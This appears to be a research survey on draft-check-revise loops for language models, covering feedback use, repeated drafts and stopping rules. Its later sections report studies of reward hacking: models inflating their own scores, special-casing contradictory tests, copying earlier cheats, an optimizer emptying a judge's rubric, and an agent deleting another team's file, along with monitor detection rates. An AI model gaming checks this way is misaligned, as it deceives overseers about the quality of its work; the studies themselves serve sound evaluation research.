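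Their method draws eight solutions, puts each through four rounds of continuing, criticizing and correcting, and takes a majority vote over the results. No outside checker is involved. These are the percentages of right answers on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems:

| Model | One answer | Vote over 8 | Best of 8, chosen by a scoring model | 8 refined, then a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
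| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.2 | 29.4 | 29.6 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.8 | 59.2 | 61.4 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 81.0 | 81.6 |

Both methods in the comparison use eight solutions, but they use different amounts of computation. Each round takes three calls to the model, so refining eight solutions takes 104 calls, while the plain vote takes eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give the plain vote the same computation. A fairer comparison would be with a vote over roughly a hundred solutions, but these results don't show how well that would do. If the solutions are as repetitive as the grouping suggests, it might not do much better than a vote over eight.

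Critique also contributed little to the most dramatic result. When the researchers removed the critique and had the smallest model just continue and correct its solutions, it still reached 55.6 percent. Perhaps the extra rounds let a very small model finish or tidy up incomplete work.

*SEAM* has a better-matched comparison. In this system, which Zhang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, published in November 2026, a model writes questions about images that are meant to trip up another model. A question succeeds if a model judge finds it valid and the target model then answers with something false. If the judge rejects the question, its report names the fault. If the question is valid but the target answers correctly, the system analyzes the answer and suggests how to change the question. The researchers compared one attempt with two ways of using a second attempt, on 300 images per target:

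| Method | Valid, GPT-5.2 as target | Successful, GPT-5.2 | Valid, Kimi K2.5 as target | Successful, Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 76.7% | 15.0% | 72.7% | 12.0% |
| Best of two independent questions | 78.7% | 17.3% | 75.0% | 12.7% |
| One question, revised once if it fails | 97.7% | 28.7% | 95.0% | 19.3% |

Revision did clearly better here. The second row also shows that drafts can be far from independent. If questions for GPT-5.2 had failed independently, two attempts would have produced at least one valid question for about 95 percent of the images, but they did so for only 78.7 percent. Unless the system sometimes discarded a valid question, the second attempt must usually have failed on the images where the first had failed.

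Two things gave revision an advantage. It used an extra model call to analyze the target's answer, which the count of attempts leaves out. The judge that wrote the error reports also decided which questions were valid, so revision could have produced questions that passed the judge without being valid. This second advantage probably explains little of the gain, because people who reviewed 900 questions from the various versions of the system agreed with 95.1 percent of the judge's approvals.

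### Why the results differ

The clearest difference is in the information the writer gets about the failure. In *SEAM*, it received the requirement the question had missed or the target's answer, and it could not have worked out that answer alone. GPT-4's repairs improved when they drew on comments from programmers who understood the fault. The film ratings added no information, and revision did harm.

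A detailed error report helps only if the writer can use it. DeepSeek-Prover received exact error reports from Lean and did no better, possibly because the reports flagged names that had changed since its training and didn't supply the new ones. Some reports also make sense only alongside the draft. When the failed proof wasn't shown, both models did as well with another problem's error report as with the right one. In the Korvin example, a writer starting afresh can use "the book appeared in 1947" but not "remove at least 3 words". A loop can therefore discard the draft and keep the parts of the report that state facts, which keeps the writer from copying the old draft and still passes on what the check found.

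Studies also differ in how they count the computation used. *Seq@K* (2026), which proposes a standard score for a series of revisions, requires anyone who reports one to state the kind of feedback, the checker and the number of attempts. It doesn't require the length of the prompts, though counting this made a doubtful result for revision worse in the Lean experiment. *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues for revision. Once additional votes stop helping, a short review of each existing solution can improve accuracy more per word written than a few more full solutions. However, the proof assumes that a review makes solutions more accurate on average, which the other studies dispute.

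Length may matter most for prose, and none of these studies tests it. Suppose a text of eight paragraphs makes 40 claims, and the writer gets each one right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. Only about 13 percent of drafts would be free of errors. Even with a perfect checker, redrafting would take about 62 paragraphs on average to get one clean text, and dozens of good paragraphs would be discarded because of errors elsewhere in the draft. A reviser would need to change only the two or so wrong claims, provided it left the others alone.

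Redrawing one paragraph at a time removes most of this disadvantage. If each paragraph makes five claims, 77 percent of paragraphs are right at the first attempt, and the loop writes about ten paragraphs instead of 62. This works for a survey or a reference article, where paragraphs stand largely on their own. It works less well for an argument, where a new paragraph may no longer fit the one after it.

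## Can models act on a correct error report?

Revising a draft saves work only if the writer can carry out the corrections it receives. When a loop fails, the checker may have described the fault wrongly, or the writer may have received a correct report and still not fixed the draft. The outcome looks the same either way. If q is the chance that the report identifies the fault correctly, e is the chance that the writer then fixes it, and lucky repairs are rare, the repair rate is roughly

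α = q × e

An α of 0.3 could come from a checker that is right 30 percent of the time and a writer that fixes everything in the report, or from a perfect checker and a writer that fixes 30 percent of the faults. In the second case, work on the checker would not raise α.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, published in September 2026, tests the writing model separately from the checker. Jiang and colleagues used one program both to write the error reports and to decide whether a draft passed, so every report was correct and listed every remaining violation.

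### Nineteen models with exact reports

The tests used three families of rules, with 480 cases in each:

- Exact length: the text must have a given number of words, from 10 to 500, and contain a few given words or phrases.
- Required words: the text must contain given words, sometimes at a given position or at the end of a given sentence. Most of these cases also fix the number of words or sentences.
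- Combined rules: the text must have a given number of sentences and either avoid certain words or keep every sentence within a given length.

For the last two families, each case came with a human-written text that met all the rules, so none was impossible. The researchers ran 12 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters themselves and used seven others through online services. Each model wrote a draft and could revise it up to eight times. These are the final success rates for some of them, in percent:

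| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.1 | 42.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
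| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

The two strongest models solved nearly everything, but on exact length they needed several rounds to do it. Their first drafts almost always had the wrong number of words:

| Model | First draft | 1 revision | 2 revisions | 4 revisions | 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 71.8 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
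| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 25.8 | 56.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 30.0 |

Both leading models would have looked unreliable if the loop had allowed only two revisions. The results for the combined rules are much weaker evidence about revision, because these two models met those rules in more than 96 percent of first drafts.

Llama 3.1 8B did much better on average than Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many parameters. Most of that lead came from exact length, and the two were about equal on the combined rules. Size still mattered among closely related models. In the main Qwen3 series, success on exact length rose steadily from 1.5 percent at 1.7 billion parameters to 30.0 percent at 32 billion. Training evidently matters too, and can outweigh size when the models come from different companies. Where they could, the researchers turned off the reasoning mode of the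 models they ran themselves. This may have hurt Qwen3 more than Llama 3.1, which has no such mode.

The prompt format made a large difference. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 79.0 percent of the exact-length cases with its own chat format and on 47.7 percent with a plain-text format.

### The same draft for different models

A model might do well at revision only because its first drafts are close to the target. To test this, Jiang and colleagues took 240 exact-length cases and paired Llama 3.1 8B with each of three other models. Both models in a pair revised Llama's drafts, and then both revised the other model's drafts:

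| Writer of the first draft | Llama 3.1 8B revises | The other model revises |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, paired with Qwen3 14B | 76.2% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 84.6% | 15.8% |
| Llama, paired with Gemma 2 9B | 76.2% | 33.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | 25.4% |
| Llama, paired with GLM-4 9B | 76.2% | 12.9% |
| GLM-4 9B | 85.4% | 8.3% |

Llama led by 42.5 to 77.1 points when the models revised identical starting texts, so its advantage came from revising. Each model used its own chat format, which could account for part of the gap.

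### A length correction that goes wrong

Suppose the Korvin biography must have exactly 120 words and the draft has 130. The report tells the writer to remove 10. Several things can happen:

| Edit | New length | Words off target |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 10 words | 120 | 0 |
| Removes 4 words | 126 | 6 too many |
| Removes 15 words | 115 | 5 too few |
| Removes 25 words | 105 | 15 too few |
| Rewords a sentence without changing the count | 130 | 10 too many |

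If a draft is d words over the target and the writer makes k times the needed correction, the new error is (1 − k)d. The error shrinks only when k is between 0 and 2. A writer that always makes half the needed correction gets closer every round. One that always makes 2.5 times the needed correction goes from 10 words too many to 15 too few, then to about 22 too many. A writer with k = 0 gets the same report again, so it has no new information to act on.

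Jiang and colleagues measured single edits by giving ten models the same texts and asking them to add or remove between 1 and 50 words. Qwen3 8B left the word count unchanged in 49.8 percent of its edits, and Llama 3.1 8B in 5.8 percent. Llama moved the count in the right direction 90.1 percent of the time, and Qwen 47.4 percent. Llama was also more likely to end up further from the target than it started (21.1 against 14.2 percent), but it succeeded far more often over eight rounds. Overshooting probably does less harm than doing nothing because it produces a new error report.

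However, a model can make good single edits and still miss an exact length. Gemma 2 9B's typical edit came fairly close to the request in both directions, but the model succeeded in only 29.6 percent of the exact-length cases because a text that is one word off still fails.

Missing the request does not fully explain why some models did nothing. Using only Qwen3 8B's internal activity just before the model began to revise, a simple classifier correctly identified whether the draft was too long or too short 88 percent of the time. This suggests that much of the trouble came after the model had read the report, though it doesn't prove that the model used the information when writing.

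### Repeated drafts

Most failed runs repeated an earlier draft word for word. This happened in 84.8 percent of the failures on exact length, 78.7 percent on required words and 90.2 percent on combined rules. In about half or more of the failures in each family, the last three drafts were identical. Other failed runs cycled through two to four drafts.

Among exact-length runs that were still failing after four revisions, those with more repeated drafts were much less likely to recover in the next four. The comparison accounted for how far each draft was from the target and which model wrote it. If a run without repeats had a 50 percent chance of recovering, an otherwise similar run made up entirely of repeats would have had about a 4.5 percent chance. A loop could therefore stop when a draft is repeated, although the repetition may result from the trouble rather than cause it.

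More rounds rarely led a failed run to succeed. When Jiang and colleagues extended 144 failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, 10 of them by Llama 3.1 8B.

### Clearing the conversation history

If earlier drafts in the prompt encourage a model to repeat itself, removing them should help. Jiang and colleagues took 203 exact-length runs that had started repeating and continued each in two ways. One version kept the whole conversation, and the other kept only the task, the current draft and its report:

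| Model | Change in the share producing a new draft next | Final success with full history | Final success after clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (83 runs) | +42.2 points | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| GLM-4 9B (120 runs) | +49.2 points | 3.3% | 8.3% |

Clearing the history often broke the repetition, but most runs still failed. With three other models on the other two families of rules, clearing the history changed the share of runs that escaped repetition by −60.6 to +36.0 points, depending on the model and task. The final success rate changed by no more than 6.2 points, except in one group of only 11 runs.

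Clearing the history can backfire partly because it can give the model the same prompt again. In 209 of these runs, the model had repeated its first draft at the first revision, and clearing the history recreated the prompt that had just produced the repeat. Because the models wrote without randomness, 199 of the 209 runs produced the same draft again.

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied why models repeat a failure, using six very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) that had to call other programs. Gumaan compared the probability of four possible calls before and after the prompt recorded that one of them had failed. The probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When a neutral acknowledgment replaced the error message, 83 percent of the increase remained. The models were mainly copying text from the prompt, and misunderstanding the error played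 little part.

Telling a model not to repeat a failed call did not clearly reduce repetition. Deleting the failed call from the prompt raised the share of failures that were exact repeats from 31 to 80 percent. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong almost eliminated exact repeats in the tests of single decisions.

That remedy suits commands better than prose. A model revising a biography should keep nearly all of the text, so it usually needs to see the draft. Earlier drafts can also help. When *Seq@K* replaced them with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on health questions but hardly changed on coding tasks.

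### Critiques that withhold the answer

A length report states the whole correction, but many correct reports only identify a mistake and leave the writer to work out what should replace it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by a different Jiang, tested reports of this kind. One model tried to answer a question. If it was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini received the right answer, along with a worked solution where one existed, and wrote a critique meant not to reveal the answer. A program masked the answer if it appeared anyway. The first model could try up to ten times.

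The critiques helped a lot. On competition mathematics, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3 percent, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But all five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell short of the accuracy they would have reached by using all the valid feedback. On the mathematics problems, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 percent below that level. On multiple-choice questions, models often repeated the same one or two wrong options.

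The researchers had another model classify the problems that the two versions of Claude never solved. Depending on the test, it labeled 62.8 to 100 percent of them "feedback resistance", meaning that Claude failed to use a clear and accurate critique. Most of the rest came from poor critiques, so this feedback was less exact than a word count.

The term "resistance" may also be misleading. A model can accept that its third step is wrong and still be unable to do it correctly. On a multiplication task with unfamiliar rules, no model passed 20 percent accuracy after ten rounds, which looks more like a lack of skill than resistance. The researchers found no clear link between the failures and overconfidence, familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Drawing 25 answers at a time and discarding those the model had already tried raised accuracy but did not close the gap.

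### Reports that name what is missing

Models do better when the report contains more of the solution. In RefineBench, Lee and colleagues built most of the checklists from reference answers, so a missed item could reveal part of what the answer should contain. The table shows the share of answers that met every item, in percent:

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, missed items listed |
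|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B corrected length very well but did poorly here. Adding a missing point of law takes far more knowledge of the subject than adding ten words. A model's ability to act on a report therefore depends on the kind of correction needed, and a designer can't measure it on one kind and assume it holds for the rest.

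Two further tests separate the effect of knowing the criteria from the effect of knowing which ones the answer missed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the whole checklist with no indication of what it had missed, it reached 75.8 percent, far more than with no checklist. Marking the missed items added about 19 points. When the reports covered only half of the checklist, models fixed most of the faults in that half and made little progress on those in the other half.

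### Vague and specific requests

The least informative feedback is a request such as "improve it". *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) compared such requests with specific ones over 12 turns, using four models and 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, code and mathematics.

Vague requests tended to stop helping after the first few turns. In response to such requests, Claude Sonnet 4's code grew to more than 40 times its original length and became less likely to work. Specific requests changed the quality they named, sometimes at the expense of another. Asking for more novel ideas made them more original at first but less feasible over time. When models were asked for faster code, Claude's code passed the tests 90 percent of the time on the first turn, but pass rates for the stronger models often fell to nearly zero by the fourth.

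The design explains part of this collapse. From the second turn on, each model saw its previous output and the new request but not the original task, and a programmer working without the specification would probably break the code too.

The most surprising result was in mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B ended with about 82 percent of its answers right when asked repeatedly to explain each step in more detail, compared with about 34 percent when asked to "improve" them. Writing out the steps may well have exposed mistakes. But 82 percent is remarkably high for a small model on difficult competition problems, and a language model did the grading, so the figure needs confirmation. The request to explain each step is also not an error report, because it is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

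### Limits of smaller and frontier models

Smaller models gain a lot from feedback but usually still finish behind larger ones. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), feedback raised the share of problems that a small model fixed in its replies from 26 to 53 percent, and a large model's share from 70 to 89 percent. Feedback can also narrow or widen the gaps between models. In *Meeseeks* (2025), a test of instruction-following, the lead of reasoning models over others shrank or even reversed over several turns. In *Seq@K*, the gap between the best and worst models on one instruction-following test was 33.3 points with five fresh attempts but 6.7 with five attempts and feedback. On a coding test, the gap grew from 10.8 to 51.7 points.

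Mainly smaller and weaker models get stuck repeating a draft. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same code in 48 percent of its revisions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. In the length experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each had at most three runs that repeated a draft and were still failing after four revisions. But size doesn't guarantee success. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7 Plus, both available through online services, still failed about 30 and 57 percent of the exact-length cases, respectively.

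The strongest models can almost always act on an exact and complete error report when a program can define success and the loop allows enough rounds. They have more trouble when the report describes a fault in general terms, or when one text has to meet many requirements at once. *Seq@K* used Claude Opus 5.5 to assess 842 revisions by models of varying strength, and found that 44 percent dealt with all the feedback, 34 percent with some of it, and 22 percent with none.

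GPT-5.2 provides an example of the last group. Its task was to advise on side jobs and decline unrelated questions, and a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The feedback was that the reply should have declined to answer. Every revision kept the argument that painting still matters and changed only the recommended side job, from painting at live events to pet portraits to commissions. Revisions that dealt with all the feedback often failed too, especially on tasks with many criteria, because changes made to meet one requirement broke another that the previous draft had met.

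## Does revision satisfy the check but miss its purpose?

A loop can also fail when the draft passes the check but is no better for its readers, or is worse. This can happen even if nobody trains the writer and the writer doesn't target the checker's weaknesses.

### How a loop puts pressure on its checker

Suppose a checker gives each draft a score S = Q + E, where Q is the quality the designer cares about and E is the checker's error. The score rises whenever ΔQ + ΔE > 0, so a loop that keeps every higher-scoring revision will keep one that lowers quality by one point and raises the error by two. The next round then builds on that revision. Even random edits would drift toward drafts the checker overrates, though a writer that reads the checker's comments can probably reach them faster. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the same mechanism in training, in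 choosing among outputs and in revising text.

The Korvin biography shows two easy ways to pass a check without serving its purpose. The first is padding. If the 120-word maximum were a minimum, the writer could bring the second draft from 114 words to 123 by adding "Her work on the lake was patient and careful", which nothing in the table supports. The second is deletion, which can satisfy rules that forbid things. The first draft misquoted the letter, and dropping the letter would have satisfied the rule on quotations just as well as correcting the quotation. Even a biography that said only "Edda Korvin was a limnologist" would break none of the four original rules. Deletion is also often the easiest revision because it requires no new information.

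### The application essays

The clearest experiment on prose is in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024). Reward hacking means earning a good score through flaws in the scoring. The researchers had either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 revise 23 personal essays, which people had written for college applications, five times each. The same model, under different instructions, also judged the essays. It commented on each version and scored it from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality.

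The researchers also hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to score the essays with the same rubric. Three of them read each essay, and nobody read two versions of the same one.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then scored the revised essays much higher than the human raters did, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, the human scores leveled off after one revision or fell in the last few.

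One published run shows how revision can satisfy the check but miss its purpose. A student's essay about leading a speaking team ended with a joke: "Oh, and did I mention that we got into the top 3?" The judge's feedback was that the essay needed deeper reflection, so the author added two sentences after the joke about trust, motivation and collaboration. The judge raised its score for depth from 7 to 9, but many readers would say the addition ruined the ending. The next revision left the essay unchanged, yet the judge lowered its score for detail from 9 to 7, so some of the variation in these scores is noise.

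Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. These are the results for GPT-3.5:

| | Judge sees 1 earlier round | Judge sees 3 earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Author sees 1 | Clear gap between judge and people | No significant gap |
| Author sees 3 | No significant gap | Largest gap |

One proposed explanation is that a single model playing both roles falls for the same shortcuts in each, and that a shared history makes the roles more alike. This is plausible, but the same model played both roles in all four settings, so sharing a model cannot be the whole explanation. The settings that showed no gap may also have had too few essays, at 23 each, to reveal one.

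Another judge, also GPT-3.5 with the same rubric, scored each essay without seeing the history or influencing the revisions. Its scores stayed close to the human ones. Evidently, GPT-3.5 could score these essays about as people did, but the loop distorted its scores.

GPT-4 inflated its scores less. Human scores lagged behind the judge's in the middle rounds but rose toward the end, so the later revisions may have been real improvements. Two models are too few to show that stronger models are safer.

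### Self-bias and side effects

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, found a similar gap in translation. Six models translated sentences, then criticized and revised their own translations for up to ten rounds, keeping a revision only if they scored it higher. The researchers measured self-bias, the average amount by which a model's score for its own text exceeds the text's measured quality.

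Over ten rounds of translating from Yoruba, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini increasingly overrated their own translations. On a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect), this self-bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 points for GPT-4 and from 9.62 to 17.6 for Gemini. One person rated 50 translations by each model before and after the ten rounds and found no measurable improvement, although an automatic measure of fluency rose.

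In one translation example, the speaker describes mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are, but GPT-4 wrote that four rats had developed diabetes. After two revisions, GPT-4 had changed "he added" to "he elaborated" but still described the rats as diabetic. It raised its own score for the translation from −11 to 0, while the human score stayed at −11. When a separate program that could see a correct translation marked the errors, GPT-4 got the meaning right within two revisions.

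Selection alone had the same effect. When a small Llama 2 model generated candidate translations and chose the one it rated highest, its self-bias rose from 8.75 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. More candidates give the model more chances to find one that it overrates.

Sometimes the check measures its target well, but revision causes a harm that the check doesn't measure. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues, February 2024) reports that a loop that revised tweets to get more engagement from simulated people also made the tweets more toxic. A more accurate measure of engagement would not have prevented this, because the loop had no check for toxicity.

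### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the essay experiment with models from 2025 or 2026 and human raters. The closest new evidence from human judgments is *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), which asked subject experts to compare original answers with refined ones. When experts chose an answer refined through critique as the best, 52 percent of them thought it needed no further work, compared with 42 percent when they chose the original. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the result suggests neither a decline like the one in the GPT-3.5 essays nor a clear benefit.

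Removing the judge doesn't solve the problem. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model that kept refining answers without a judging step made them longer, and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40 percent of the time. An imperfect judge may still be better than accepting every revision.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) shows that the pressure still exists with recent models in commercial use. It describes several months of running loops in which one model rewrites another's instructions to raise that model's score. One loop was meant to make a judge model's ratings of software match those of human reviewers. The optimizing model replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then stopped giving ratings, and a program filled in a 3 for each missing rating. Because 3 happened to be closer to the reviewers' average than the judge's own ratings had been, the average error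 fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the loop adopted the empty rubric.

### Whether fixed rules resist gaming

Wahi's remedy is to give fixed rules authority over model judges, but a fixed rule, the automatic 3, let the empty rubric win. A draft can also pass a program's check without serving the rule's purpose.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models do this. It changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, but a test requires it to reject 7. A model can pass only by breaking the instructions, perhaps by adding a special case for 7, so every pass counts as cheating. The prompt told models to prioritize the instructions over the tests and to stop if a test was wrong.

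GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of repairs to real software projects when one expected result was wrong, and on 54 percent when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9 percent of short exercises with one wrong result. Stronger models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

The loop itself had a fairly small effect. Averaged over all models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the pass rate on the genuine software tasks from 80 to 83 percent and the cheating rate on the contradictory tasks from 33 to 38 percent.

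Impossible checks can also arise by accident in writing. If a rule required a 400-word biography of Korvin, the table would not provide enough material, and a writer that had to pass would need to pad the text or invent facts.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used a similar design with newer models, giving agents a programming problem with one faulty test and forbidding them to cheat. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents working in teams cheated. Most check-and-revise loops also include some form of the statement that work passing the check is accepted.

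Vaid also found that a rejected cheat can still do harm. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw such a cheat in the team's record also cheated. In another test, 72 of 84 agents copied a cheat that appeared as their own earlier attempt. A reviser usually sees its failed draft, so it may repeat a cheat that the check has already caught. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

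The differences between current models are very large. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the results for more of the 20 models:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
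|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. It met the stated goal much as a writer satisfies a check by deleting the flagged sentence.

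These rates are not comparable with those from ImpossibleBench, because Gray Swan's measure covers tampering with the scorer as well as crossing boundaries. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing, warns against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. Rankings can also change with the setting. In an experiment Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of these tests concern code or agents, so they don't show how often a model will pad a biography.

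A fixed rule resists gaming only when it covers the whole purpose of the check. The only goal of a graph-coloring task is a valid coloring of a network, so any answer that passes the check also meets the goal. Few rules about prose cover their whole purpose. Model judges cover more of it, but they can also be gamed, and researchers have led some of them to accept answers with no content. A simple rule can at least reject an empty answer before it reaches a judge.

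### Remedies

The cheapest remedy is to let the writer stop. Zhong and colleagues tried this and also compared strict instructions, which told the model to stop and report a wrong test, with looser ones. These are the cheating rates when two tests contradicted each other:

| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | GPT-5, short exercises | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions | GPT-5, software repairs | 66% | 54% |
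| Strict instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, software repairs | 55% | 50% |
| Option to flag the task for a person and quit | GPT-5, software repairs | 54% | 9% |
| Option to flag the task for a person and quit | o3, software repairs | 49% | 12% |

The option to quit helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. It also slightly lowered performance on genuine tasks, presumably because models sometimes gave up on problems they could have solved. The equivalent in a writing loop is a reply such as "the table does not contain enough for 400 words", which the loop has to accept as a valid way to end.

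When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from models, cheating fell to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer of the genuine tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored that performance, though models could still write code that special-cased the tests. The same trade-off applies to prose, since a writer can't use an error report it never receives. A designer could report some rules to the writer and hide others. But if the loop keeps generating drafts until one passes a hidden rule, it still favors drafts that the rule wrongly passes. The hidden check therefore has to run after the loop ends, and a failure should not trigger another draft.

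Wahi uses a related method, planting cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score is evidence of cheating. For biographies, a designer could remove the birth year from a table but require one in the text, so any draft that passes contains an invented year. Wahi reports that planted cases were useful in practice but did not run a controlled comparison.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's verdict depends on earlier ones. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, either with no history or with a note saying that the text was a revision and giving a supposed previous score. The researchers chose that score at random from below the passing mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points, and GPT-4.1's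 fell by 14.

The history raised scores in the essay experiment and lowered them here, so it can evidently distort verdicts in either direction. Neither a warning to ignore the note nor step-by-step reasoning removed the effect. Leaving out the history has no downside and is probably worth doing in most loops.

Hiding earlier rounds from the judge isn't enough, though. The models in Xu and colleagues' experiment saw only the latest round, and their self-bias still grew. In Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, the judge that stayed close to human opinion saw no earlier rounds, but it also had no influence on the revisions, which may have mattered as much. They did not test a judge that saw no earlier rounds but whose feedback guided the revisions.

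*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from another model family to measure how far the working judge overrates the text. One measure is the share of criteria that the working judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. The experiments concern training, but the same measure would work in the final audit of a writing loop. If the share rises from the first draft to the last, the loop is probably exploiting the working judge.

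How much an auditor catches depends on the task. In ImpossibleBench, model monitors detected 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on short exercises but only 42 to 65 percent on software repairs. Judges from different companies also share many mistakes, as Kohli's panel showed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The auditor should also stay outside the revision loop, because once its verdicts guide revision, the text can change to satisfy the auditor without improving, just as it can with the first judge.

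Evidence from people exposed the inflated essay scores, but no experiment here tests whether regular human sampling stops a loop from producing texts that pass the check but miss its purpose. Small samples are likely to miss rare faults. If 10 percent of accepted texts have this problem, a random sample of 20 will contain at least one of them about 88 percent of the time. If 1 percent do, the chance is about 18 percent. The readers also need the sources, because the translation with the diabetic rats reads well without the original. If the sample includes some unlabeled first drafts, the same readers can judge whether revision helped.

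## When should the loop stop?

Revision can spoil a good draft as well as mend a bad one, so every extra round carries a risk as well as a cost. The stopping rule determines how many rounds a draft goes through and which version the reader gets. These are the rules in common use:

| Rule | The loop ends when | It works well if |
|---|---|---|
| First pass | The checker accepts a draft | The checker rarely accepts bad drafts |
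| Fixed number of rounds | The count runs out | Revision helps on average, and all drafts need about the same amount |
| Several passes in a row | One draft passes, say, five checks | The checker's mistakes vary from one check to the next |
| No further change | Successive versions are nearly the same | A draft that has settled is usually good |
| Repeated draft | The writer returns an earlier draft word for word | A writer that repeats itself rarely recovers, as in the length experiments |
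| Best draft so far | The budget is spent, and the loop returns the version with the highest score | Scores follow quality |
| Escalation | A draft keeps failing, and a person takes over | Few drafts get that far |

Requiring a draft to pass several checks in a row makes the test much stricter. If a checker passes 20 percent of bad drafts and its mistakes are independent, only 0.03 percent of bad drafts will pass five times in a row. But if it also rejects 10 percent of good drafts, 59 percent of those will pass all five checks. Repeating the check also doesn't help with problems the checker consistently misses, such as the tannery sentence.

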